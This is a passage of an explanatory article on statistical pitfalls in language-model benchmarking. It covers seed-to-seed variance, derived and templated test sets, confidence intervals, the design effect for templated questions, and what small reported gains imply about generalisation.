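# Small gains on a single derived test set: what they show about generalisation, and how to build out-of-distribution variants

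## What a reported gain claims, and the steps the claim needs

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a rule for marking responses. Researchers who work on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write text, including answers to questions) rely heavily on benchmarks. Typically, a team changes how a model learns, tests it on a benchmark before and after the change, and reports that accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, rose by a few percentage points.

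Readers usually want to know whether the model is now better at problems it hasn't seen before. This broader ability is called generalisation, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli et al., 2022) loosely defines as carrying knowledge and strategies over from past experience to new experience. Inferring better generalisation from a gain of a few points takes several steps, and good evidence for one step can be no evidence for the next.

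### A running example, and the vocabulary

In an invented example, a team has a language model that scores 62% on a test of 200 arithmetic word problems. A program wrote the problems by putting different names and numbers into 40 templates, with five problems per template. The team trains the model further with a new method, and does this three times, starting from the original model each time. The resulting models score 65%, 67% and 72%. The mean is 68%, so the team writes that its method improves mathematical reasoning by six points.

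The original model answers 124 questions correctly, and the three trained models answer 130, 134 and 144. Each question is worth half a point, so the headline gain is twelve questions, or six points. The best and worst trained models differ by seven points, which is more than the gain.

The 62% is the baseline, the score against which the team measures its gain. A training recipe consists of the method, the training data and the settings. Each training run carries out the recipe once and produces one model. The three models differ because training involves random choices, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained open models to reason in Greek, and the training seed set the starting values of the weights they added and the order of the training data. Models also often pick their words with some randomness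 when they answer, so the same model can score differently on the same test twice. This randomness can have a seed too, so an author who writes "three seeds" should say whether they were used for training or for answering.

A test is in-distribution when its questions come from the same source and process as the training data. In the example, suppose the same program generated both the test and the training problems. An out-of-distribution test changes some property of the data relative to training. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, includes even tests that look like the training data on the surface but differ in source, format, language or style.

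People often object that results like the team's come from a "small sample", and it helps to ask what is being sampled.

- Training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had 59,107 training examples and 1,000 test questions, which is plenty of both. But they ran the recipe only three times, and changing nothing except the training seed moved the score by 7.7 points.
- Test questions. AIME'24, a mathematics competition that researchers use as a benchmark, has 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds more than three points, as Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, point out.
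- Training examples. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained some of their models on 128 examples.

Having few runs or few test questions makes the reported number uncertain. The number of training examples is part of the method, not the measurement. Needing only 128 examples may be an advantage, though a different 128 might have produced a different model.

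### Tests made out of other tests

The 200 questions in the example are a derived test set, made from an existing benchmark or question generator (the source benchmark). There are five common ways to make one.

- Splitting a benchmark and testing on one part. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, cut benchmarks in half, trained on duplicates of one half and tested on both.
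- Keeping a subset. MATH500 is 500 problems out of a larger benchmark, MATH.
- Translating. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested their models on Greek versions of GSM8K, a popular set of English grade-school word problems.
- Paraphrasing. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) puts each question to the models in its original wording and in up to five rewordings.
- Filling templates. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and wrote 50 versions of each, 5,000 questions in all.

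The running example depends on templates. In one template from *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), paraphrased here, someone sees a whale of a certain length with some remoras attached, each a certain number of inches long, and the task is to find what percentage of the whale's length the remoras add up to. The template has slots for ten names, three animals, thirty remora counts, twenty remora lengths and five ratios between whale and remoras, which makes 90,000 different questions. It also includes a formula for the answer, so nobody has to solve them by hand. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) applies the same idea to MATH, replacing each fixed question with small functions that produce the inputs, the problem and the solution.

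That example shows most of the appeal of derived tests. Having people write new questions is slow and expensive, as *YourBench* (2025) notes, while a program can write them for almost nothing and mark the replies as well. A program also lets researchers control difficulty. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators with automatic checkers and adjustable complexity, and Mirzadeh and colleagues made their questions harder or easier by adding or removing clauses. Fresh numbers also help address the concern that questions from famous benchmarks may have ended up in the training data.

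Derivation brings in little new material, though. GSM8K in Greek still asks GSM8K's questions, and 5,000 questions from 100 templates still pose 100 problems.

### Three steps from "six points" to "generalises better"

The team's claim about mathematical reasoning needs three things to be true. The gain must come back if the team reruns the recipe with new training seeds (repetition), hold on new questions from the same source (same-source generalisation), and hold on questions from a different source that test the same ability (transfer). Each can fail while the other two hold, so showing transfer doesn't establish repetition or same-source generalisation.

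The first step is to show that the gain repeats across training runs. If the team trains twenty more models and nearly all of them score between 61% and 63%, the recipe does almost nothing on average, and the first three runs were lucky. The 72% model may still be a good one, and may keep its lead on new questions and on an outside exam. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrated this difference between a trained model and a training method with two companies. One sells an instrument that classifies blood cells, and needs to know how good the single classifier it ships is. The other sells a mail program that learns to filter junk, so it ships the learning algorithm itself, which trains anew on each customer's mail. A paper about a training method is in the mail company's position, and for that case Dietterich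 concluded that one has to run the algorithm several times and measure how much the results vary.

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write the quantity at stake as

τ = E[y(a)] − E[y(∅)],

where y(a) is the score with the change to the recipe, y(∅) is the score without it, and E stands for the expected value, the average over random variation. The team's 68 − 62 estimates τ from three runs. König and colleagues add that a reliable difference still has to come from the change one has in mind. If the new method also involved a lot more computation, maybe any extra training would have done the same, which is why *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) looks for comparisons at an equal compute budget.

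Same-source generalisation can fail even when the gain repeats across runs. Suppose every run gains about six points, but the twelve extra correct answers all come from three templates about percentages. The source usually yields one such template in forty, and this test happened to get three. On a fresh set of 40 templates from the same source, the gain would shrink to about four questions, or two points. Putting new numbers in the old 40 templates wouldn't reveal this, because the same three percentage templates would still be there. An outside exam with many percentage questions would still show the full gain, so transfer to that exam holds.

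NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on benchmark accuracy without differing significantly on generalized accuracy. Scores on a test of this size can also move without any change to the model. Epoch AI, a research group, ran one open model on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 questions, with different prompts and sampling settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread equal to the team's six-point gain, and Epoch AI found the differences statistically insignificant.

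A repeatable gain may still fail to transfer. Twenty more runs could average 68%, and a thousand questions from new templates could confirm it, yet the models could do no better than the original on word problems from an ordinary school textbook. Boglioni and colleagues report a similar case. They trained OPT 30B, an open language model, on 128 examples from SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Over three runs it averaged 96.1% on SNLI's own test questions, with a spread of 0.1, so the result was repeatable. It scored 86.0% on MNLI, a related dataset, but only 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. The SNLI score did not predict the PAWS result, though PAWS, which consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words, may not test quite the same ability, and these are scores, not gains over a baseline.

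Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide transfer further into "extrapolation" and "conceptualization". Extrapolation goes from one benchmark to others, and evidence for it comes mostly from running those other benchmarks. Conceptualization goes from benchmarks to the task itself, such as from word problems to mathematical reasoning, and requires an argument that the questions represent the task properly. Papers have long skipped that argument. Claims broader than the task behind them are one of 22 recurring concerns that Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, collected from 257 papers going back to 1981.

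Gains sometimes transfer well. Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, for years the central benchmark in image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt it from new images using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed intact. Six learning algorithms that had raised scores on ImageNet also brought similar gains on a different image dataset, ImageNot. For that study, researchers trained the models from scratch on the new images. The team in the example would have to apply an already trained model to new data, which seems a harder test.

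### What the model may have learned

Why would a gain hold on new questions from one source but disappear on questions from other sources? In the earlier whale example, a model may have seen the same whale and remoras in its training data and memorised the answer, in which case it would fail if the numbers changed.

The model may instead have learned the regularities of the source. The 90,000 remora questions have only five different answers (4, 5, 10, 20 and 25 percent), because the template calculates the whale's length from one of five ratios. A model that picks up on this has a decent chance of answering any of the 90,000 correctly, including those it never saw in training, without understanding percentages any better than before. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) proposes the more general hypothesis that templated benchmarks contain regularities that models quickly learn to exploit.

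Or the model may have the ability, in which case it should matter little who wrote the question or which animals are in it.

New questions from the same source can reveal a model that has only memorised questions, but they can't distinguish one that has learned patterns specific to that source from one that has learned percentages. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term shallow generalisation for gains that reach unseen questions from one benchmark but don't extend to related benchmarks. Real models presumably do some of all three, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how much of each.

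This also limits what a larger experiment can show. Let G(D) be the average gain over all training seeds and all the questions a source D could produce. The team's six-point gain is an estimate of G(D) for its template program. More runs and more questions (from new templates, not just new numbers) would bring the estimate closer to G(D), and enough of both could bring it within a tenth of a point. That would settle repetition and same-source generalisation. Transfer concerns G(D′), the gain on another source D′, and more questions from D can't measure it unless we assume the two sources behave alike, which is what is in doubt. Ten thousand more remora questions would still have the same five answers, so the team has to test its models on questions from another source to measure transfer.

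## Variation between training runs and how to report it

The team in the example trained the model three times and got 65%, 67% and 72%. Nothing in the training recipe explains the difference, and nobody knows what a fourth run would score. Whether the six-point gain would appear again if the team retrained depends on how much scores vary between runs, and three scores give little evidence of that.

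### What a training seed controls

The seed is the number from which a computer starts generating random-looking numbers. Those numbers set the starting weights and the order of the training data, and may also determine which parts of the network are briefly switched off during training (a common technique called dropout), as Bethard explains in *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022). Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee the same model, because some software has been known to give different results from the same seed, especially on graphics processors.

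Such details matter even after hours of training because training amplifies tiny differences. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated an experiment by Summers and Dinneen, who had changed a single bit in the starting weights. That change alone can make the finished models disagree as much as a new seed would, though the effect depends on the length of training.

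Researchers don't always mean the same thing by a seed. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) tested models that process electrical recordings of the brain. On four of their benchmarks, each new seed also changed how the human subjects were divided into training and test groups, but on the others the division stayed fixed. A "±" after a score therefore covers more sources of variation on those four benchmarks than on the others. Jeon, Cho and Suh advise authors to state what their seeds vary.

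Suppose a team trains once with an old method and once with a new one, and the scores are 64% and 68%. Crediting the new method with the four-point gain assumes that the old method would score 64% again. The team can check this by retraining with the old method and changing only the seed. Any spread in the scores then comes from changing nothing of interest, so it serves as the control for every claimed gain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare this to measuring one object twice, to learn how precise the ruler is, before claiming that two objects differ in length.

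The 62% baseline in the running example is a finished model, so there is no training to repeat. The team can use it to test whether their recipe is better than leaving the model unchanged. If they want to attribute a gain to the new method in particular, they also need control runs that use ordinary training on the same data with the same amount of computation, and the results of those runs will vary too.

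### Three seeds in the Greek study

Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran this control only after they had spent weeks comparing versions of their training data and recipe, and had built five more training sets to fix what looked like an accuracy problem. They took one configuration, a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on examples with written-out reasoning, and trained it with three seeds, keeping the data, settings, number of training steps and test questions the same. The models always chose their most likely next word, so answering added no randomness.

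| Training seed | Score | Logic questions | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The worst and best runs differ by 7.7 points, and the standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) is 4.4. Every data or recipe effect they had measured was smaller than this difference. The largest effect they had hoped to explain from a single pair of runs was 6.3 points. The control overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

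In one of their data experiments, they picked the 15,607 training examples with the best-structured reasoning and predicted that these would beat a random selection of the same size by more than two points. The scores were 69.5 and 69.0 respectively, and a pool four times as large also scored 69.5. These scores don't support the prediction, but they also don't establish their conclusion that selection does nothing, because with noise of this size a real effect of two points could produce the same scores.

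The 7.7-point range is, if anything, a lenient threshold. When single runs have a standard deviation of 4.4, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 4.4 × √2, or 6.2. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 7.7 points about one time in five, so even an eight-point effect between two single runs would have been weak evidence.

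With seed 43, the model did much worse on logic and often failed to write its answer on the final line, where the scoring program looked first, so some of the lost points are formatting failures. The drop on logic came from true statements. The change of seed cut the share of these that the model labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, but did not affect the other answer classes. The model had started answering "unknown" instead, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret as a change in its default answer, not in its ability.

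Other measurements varied little across the three models. All three reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was between 132 and 152 words long. The language measure had little room to vary because it was already at its maximum, but length could have varied more. A team needs to estimate the variation separately for each measurement it reports.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also worked out how many runs would have settled their questions. Suppose there are n runs with each of two recipes, both with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two means then has a standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) of σ√(2/n). To count as significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. Because the observed difference itself scatters around the true one, Δ, the true difference has to be another 1.28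 standard errors larger if the experiment is to succeed 90% of the time. So Δ must be at least 3.24 × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

n ≥ 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)².

With σ = 4.4 and Δ = 6.3, the part in brackets is 2.26, its square is 5.1, and twice that is 10.2, so each recipe needs 11 runs. For an effect of 3.2 points, the part in brackets is 4.46 and each recipe needs 40 runs. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did not have the resources for 11 runs per recipe or for 40.

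The formula treats σ as known, but three runs give only a rough estimate of it, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Three runs per recipe would be enough for the 6.3-point effect if σ were 2.3, but about 400 would be needed if it were 27.7. The figure of 11 therefore suggests only that three runs are probably too few.

In the running example, σ is about 3.6 and the hoped-for effect is 6, so the formula gives eight runs per recipe. Comparing a recipe with the fixed 62% baseline takes fewer runs, because only the recipe's score varies. The formula then gives four, or perhaps six after allowing for σ being an estimate.

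The Greek study had accumulated enough runs to show that one accuracy difference was unlikely to be due to variation between runs. Six models had trained only on reasoning examples and averaged 73.6, while nine had then trained on a mix that included ordinary conversation and averaged 66.7. Shuffling the group labels would rarely produce a gap this large. Of the 5,005 ways to pick six runs out of fifteen, only about four do (p = 0.0008).

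That is much better evidence than a single pair of runs, but it isn't a clean experiment because the runs also used different versions of the training data. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos shuffled only within versions, there were just 16 possible arrangements, and the real one ranked second (p = 0.125). With an OpenAI model, the order reversed, based on one run per recipe.

### Other results that moved with the seed

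The Greek study used one model family and an unusual task, but the problem also occurs elsewhere. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. To test whether the model's decisions depended on its written reasoning, they cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler of the same length, then measured how much better the real half preserved the original decision than the filler did.

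Three models trained with the same reward but different seeds had "dependence gaps" of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each gap was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.02), yet one has the opposite sign. These results are compatible because each test assessed whether one model's gap would persist on more conversations, not what the reward does to models in general. Adding more conversations would have made all three p-values smaller, but the gaps would still have differed in sign.

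Mendi and Bent also tried a second reward, meant to increase the dependence, and got +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 in three training runs. If they had trained only one model with each reward, they could have got any of nine pairs of results. The second reward looks better in six of those pairs and worse in two, and the two rewards tie in one. They treat the training run as the unit of analysis and don't claim a difference.

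Jeon and colleagues measured how much pretraining (a first round of training on a large general dataset) helps brain-recording models after they are trained on a specific task. They compared each pretrained model with the same model trained from random weights, in 30 combinations of model and dataset, with five seeds each. The average gain was positive in 23 combinations, but only five gains exceeded twice their standard deviation across seeds. In one combination, one seed gave a loss of 0.060, while the average over all five was a gain of 0.059.

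Their threshold is rather strict, because a standard deviation describes how much single runs vary, and the mean of five runs is known more precisely than that. When Jeon and colleagues calculated ordinary 95% intervals for the means, the intervals for seven positive gains excluded zero. With 30 comparisons, one or two would be expected to do so by chance. After a correction for this, five combinations remained. By any of these counts, most of the 23 positive averages are hard to tell from noise.

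Safety scores also vary between training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models, meaning they trained finished models further, on harmless data and then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, two models trained with the same data and settings but different seeds complied with 73% and 82% of requests. Fine-tuning still substantially raised the harmfulness score in every case, so the main finding held. But someone who had trained only one model could have reached either answer on smaller questions, such as whether more random answering makes the small Llama models less safe.

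The amount of variation between training runs is hard to predict. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on 13 tasks with five seeds each. The standard deviation (which they label "variance") ranged from 0.07 points on one task to 18.22 on another. Scores tended to vary less on tasks with more training data, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25.

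Training runs with similar scores can also give different answers to the same questions. Zhou and colleagues used a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Average accuracy was 68.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points across runs, but two runs gave the same answer on only 79% of the questions.

### Whether a lucky run stays lucky

If one training run scores 72% and another 65%, the first model is not necessarily better. Jordan tested this in 2023 by training the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

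To test whether some models were really better, Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves and checked whether the runs that did best on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

This is because the models' mistakes were nearly independent from one image to the next. One image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the runs and another by 60.7%. If success on the two were independent, 21.97% of runs should get both right, and 21.83% did. Each difficult image is like a biased coin that every run tosses afresh, so a run that gets more of them right on this test set is no more likely than the others to do well on new images.

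This lets us calculate how much variation to expect from luck alone. If a fraction eᵢ of runs gets question i wrong, and mistakes on different questions are independent, the variance of the score across runs is the sum of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) over all questions, divided by n², where n is now the number of questions. For CIFAR-10, this formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, nearly all of the observed 0.149. Jordan estimated from the small excess that the models' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

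In the running example, with 200 questions and an average score of 68%, independent mistakes can produce a standard deviation of up to √(0.68 × 0.32 / 200), or 3.3 points. The three runs have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so the 72% model may be no better than the 65% model on new questions from the same source. Independence is only a rough assumption, because a model probably gets five questions from one template right or wrong together. Even if chance explains the difference between runs, the six-point gain is no more reliable, because chance also affects the mean of 68%.

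Jordan still found exceptions. Networks trained only briefly differed in real quality, and so did fine-tuned copies of BERT-large, a 2018 language model. The underlying accuracy of the BERT-large copies varied by about 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. Variation also grew when the test images differed from the training images. Networks trained on ImageNet varied by 0.034 points on similar photographs and by 0.257 points on sketches.

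More recent fine-tuning results look more like the exceptions. On a 1,000-question accuracy test, independent mistakes can't produce a standard deviation above 1.6 points. The score in the Greek study averages three subjects, which raises this limit slightly, but the study's standard deviation of 4.4 points is still well above it. The model trained with seed 43 was almost certainly worse at that test, including at handling its format, and would have stayed worse on new questions of the same kind.

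A team can run Jordan's split-half check on its own models without extra training. With three runs the result is weak evidence, since three models keep the same order on both halves one time in six by chance.

### Runs that agree on one test and diverge on another

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a more troubling kind of variation. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On new MNLI questions, all the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of answers on average.

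They then used HANS, a test built to detect models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This usually works on MNLI, but it fails on a pair like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% (guessing gives 50%). Some models had apparently adopted the shortcut almost completely and others only partly, but this difference was not visible in their MNLI scores.

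For the team in the example, a small spread between runs on the template test wouldn't guarantee a small spread on questions from elsewhere. If one run's model fails a textbook exam, the next run's might pass. The team should therefore put every run through the out-of-distribution test, not only the best one.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' later analysis of McCoy and colleagues' models. They studied the landscape of training error, in which each point is a possible set of weights and the height is the error. The models that used sentence structure and those that relied on the shortcut lay in separate valleys, which suggests two distinct solutions that fit MNLI equally well.

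In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tried to predict models' out-of-distribution accuracy by comparing their internal activity on ordinary questions. They used McCoy and colleagues' 100 models and further sets of their own. The comparisons predicted accuracy in some cases, but on one set no method did significantly better than chance, so running the out-of-distribution test is still safer.

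BERT is tiny by current standards, so today's models may not vary by 66 points between runs on such simple sentences. Jordan's image results, which come from a different kind of network, also show that runs differ more when the test data is less like the training data, though the differences are much smaller.

### Ways to report three runs

The simplest way to report a few runs is to list their scores, such as "65, 67 and 72". The list takes no more room than a summary, and readers can calculate any statistic they want from it. With dozens of runs, a plot can show the individual scores instead.

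Many papers give the range instead, which here is seven points. Fraser and colleagues, for example, draw bands from the lowest to the highest of their five runs. But a range tends to grow with the number of runs, because a new run can widen it but never narrow it. The table shows the expected range, in standard deviations, when scores follow a normal distribution. The last column concerns the interval explained below.

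| Runs | Expected range | Expected lead of the best run over the true mean | Half-width of a 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 8.98 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.85 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 1.54 | 0.72 |

With a standard deviation of 3.6 points, the expected range is about 4 points for two runs, 6 for three, 8 for five and 11 for ten, so a team that trains ten models will usually report a much wider range than a team that trains two. Comparing published ranges can therefore mislead when the numbers of runs differ. The range was 7.7 points for three runs in the Greek study and 1.2 points for McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs on MNLI, a ratio of about six. But three normally distributed scores span about 1.7 standard deviations on average and 100 span about five, so the implied standard deviations differ by a factor of nearly twenty.

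The standard deviation doesn't grow this way. In the example, the three scores lie −3, −1 and +4 points from their mean. The squares add up to 26, dividing by two (one less than the number of runs) gives 13, and the square root is 3.6. Some authors, including Zhou and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues, divide by the number of runs instead, which gives 2.9. The difference is considerable with three runs but shrinks as the number of runs grows.

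A reader who wants to know about the training recipe needs the uncertainty of the mean. The standard error is 3.6 / √3, or about 2.08 points. For a 95% interval, we multiply it by 4.30, the t-distribution value for three runs, which allows for the standard deviation being an estimate. This gives 68% ± 9 points, or 59% to 77%.

This interval includes 62%, so the three runs are compatible with a recipe that on average does nothing, does slight harm, or adds 15 points. The best single estimate is still a gain of six points.

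A common shortcut is to multiply the standard error by 1.96, which is correct only when the standard deviation is known or there are many runs. Here that would give 68 ± 4.1, which excludes 62% and reverses the conclusion. The same three scores can therefore be reported as 68 ± 2.1, 2.9, 3.6, 4.1 or 9.0, so authors have to say which measure they are using.

Adding runs narrows the interval a great deal when there are only a few. If the team went from three runs to five and the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the interval would halve in width to 68 ± 4.5 and would exclude 62%.

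All of these figures measure only the variation caused by the seed. Bethard objects to comparing methods this way because a method also has settings, such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights), and models that differ only by seed are "a small biased slice" of the models the method can produce. Of 85 language-processing papers Bethard examined, 24 compared methods by varying only the seed and another 24 used one fixed seed. The objection holds against a paper that claims its method is better in general. If the paper claims only that its recipe scores higher with these settings, varying the seed is the right experiment.

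### When one run collapses

The t-interval assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, and the Greek runs don't look that way. Two are 0.2 points apart, and the third is more than seven points lower. Applying the formula anyway gives 73.8 ± 10.9, or roughly 63 to 85. The upper end would put the recipe's average eight points above any score it has produced.

The results fit better if training usually ends near 76 but sometimes collapses to about 69. If it collapses one time in three, the true average is about 73.8, but three runs will include no collapse with probability (2/3)³, or 30%. In those cases the team would see three scores close to 76 and calculate an interval less than a point wide that excludes the true average. The interval would therefore miss the true average at least 30% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

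One collapse in three runs also leaves the rate of collapse almost unknown, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 91%. An honest report gives all three scores, describes what went wrong in the bad run, and treats the frequency of collapse as a separate question that needs more runs. Leaving out the bad run as an outlier would hide a risk that anyone using the recipe needs to know about. The average of 73.8 isn't very informative either, because no run scored near it.

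### Three against three, and the best run

Comparing only the order of the scores avoids assumptions about the shape of their distribution. Suppose the team trains three control models and three models with the new method, and all three new models beat all three controls. If the method makes no difference, every ordering of the six scores is equally likely. There are 20 ways to choose which three places the new models take, and only one gives them the top three. The chance of this result is therefore one in 20, which only just reaches the usual 5% threshold. If the team would also have reported the opposite result, with all three controls beating all three new models, the chance of getting either result is one in ten. With five runs of each kind, the chance that all the new models beat all the controls falls to one in 252.

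The team doesn't have those controls yet. It has three scores, all above a fixed baseline of 62%. If each run were equally likely to land above or below the baseline, all three would land above it one time in eight.

Reporting only the best run adds an upward bias. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true mean, and the best of five is 1.16 above. With a standard deviation of 3.6 points, a recipe that has no effect would on average appear to gain about three points from the best of three runs, and about four from the best of five. A paper that compares its own best run with a single run of another method inflates only its own score.

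In Bethard's view, by contrast, the seed is one more setting to tune, and a paper that doesn't tune it underestimates what its method can do. That is reasonable if the goal is one good model, and the team chooses it on one set of questions and reports its score on another. Tuning the seed helps only if the seeds that do best on the selection questions also do better than average on the test questions. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times, the top 15% of seeds on the selection questions were only 0.09 points better than average on the test questions. Choosing among runs was worthwhile for BERT-large, where runs differed in real quality. For both models, the best run's score doesn't show what someone else should expect from training once.

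### When a single run is enough

A second training run of a large model can be too expensive, but some claims don't need one. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives an example from speculative decoding, a technique in which a fast helper proposes several words at once and the main model accepts or rejects them. The number of words the main model accepts varied little from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.082, and by only 1.6 percentage points across settings for how randomly the model answers. From this, Verma bounded the result to within about ±2 percentage points without a second seed.

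The argument works because it concerns the behaviour of one existing system, which can be measured many times with many prompts. Verma doesn't extend it to a two-point accuracy gain from training, where differences between runs dominate and a single run gives no information about them. A claim that a method is stable from run to run also needs more than one run. Verma had to retract an earlier claim that storing a model's weights in a compressed four-bit format doesn't reduce quality, because it rested on one seed and further seeds contradicted it.

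A single run can also show that something is possible. Mendi and Bent trained one model with a reward that penalised staying silent when it should have spoken, and the share of missed opportunities fell to 15.8% while the model continued to write out its reasoning. They present this only as proof that it can happen. A single run can also be enough when the effect is very large. In the Greek study, untrained models reasoned in Greek on none of 1,000 questions and every fine-tuned model did so on more than 97%, a difference that seed noise can't plausibly explain.

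Using a standard deviation from someone else's repeated runs, or from a smaller model, assumes that the spread will be similar. Kirouane and Petrocheilos sometimes compare results from other model families with their own 7.7-point range, and they say that this is an assumption. For ordinary image classifiers, Jordan gives a better estimate that needs no retraining. With two categories, the variance of the score between runs should be about the error rate divided by twice the number of test questions, which predicted the spread very closely across 511 tasks. At 20% error on 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is one point. But the formula leaves out real differences in quality between runs, so it would not have predicted a collapse like the one at seed 43.

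## Uncertainty from the test questions and from sampled answers

If the team trained a hundred models and the average stayed at 68%, they would know how the recipe scores on these 200 questions. But the program could have produced a different 200, which might have been easier or harder for the models, and training more models doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Randomness in the models' answers adds further uncertainty.

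### The standard error of an accuracy

Take one model that answers a share p of the questions correctly, and score each answer 1 or 0. A correct answer lies 1 − p above the mean and a wrong one lies p below it, so the variance of a single score is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the accuracy is

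SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a score of 68% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 200), or 3.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 61.5% to 74.5%. Halving the width of the interval would take 800 questions.

The same 3.3 points came up earlier as the largest spread that independent mistakes could cause between training runs tested on the same questions. Here it comes from changing the questions while keeping the model fixed.

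*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) justifies this use of the formula by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. That is the right view if the team wants to know about arithmetic word problems in general. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the exception of a driving test whose questions the authorities publish in advance. Someone who only has to pass that test doesn't care about other questions, so the choice of questions adds no uncertainty.

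With one answer per question, the standard error of 3.3 points already includes the randomness in the model's answers. If a model has a 68% chance of answering each question correctly, all of the uncertainty in its score comes from that randomness. If it always gets the same 136 questions right and the other 64 wrong, all of the uncertainty comes from which questions are on the test. The formula gives 3.3 points in both cases, but sampling several answers per question would make the score more precise only in the first.

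### Questions that share a template

The formula assumes 200 independent questions, but the team's 200 questions come from only 40 templates, with five from each. A model that can solve one remora problem can probably solve the next, so the fifth question from a template adds much less information than the first.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each group has m questions and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of

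1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3. The 200 questions then give about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the standard error is 3.3 × √3, or 5.7 points. The 95% interval for a score of 68% is about 57% to 79%.

Generating more questions by putting new numbers into the same templates hardly helps. At ρ = 0.5, the 40 templates are equivalent to at most 40 / 0.5 = 80 independent questions, however many questions each one produces. Going from five to ten questions per template raises the effective number of questions from 67 to 73, while adding 40 new templates with five questions each would raise it to 133.

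A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small Qwen mathematics model on questions from GSM-Symbolic, the collection of templates that Mirzadeh and colleagues made from GSM8K, and estimated a within-template correlation of 0.74. This estimate uses each question's average over 16 answers. Single answers would correlate less because they vary more by chance. Qiu then repeatedly drew tests of 100 questions from different numbers of templates and checked how often two kinds of 95% interval contained the score on the whole pool.

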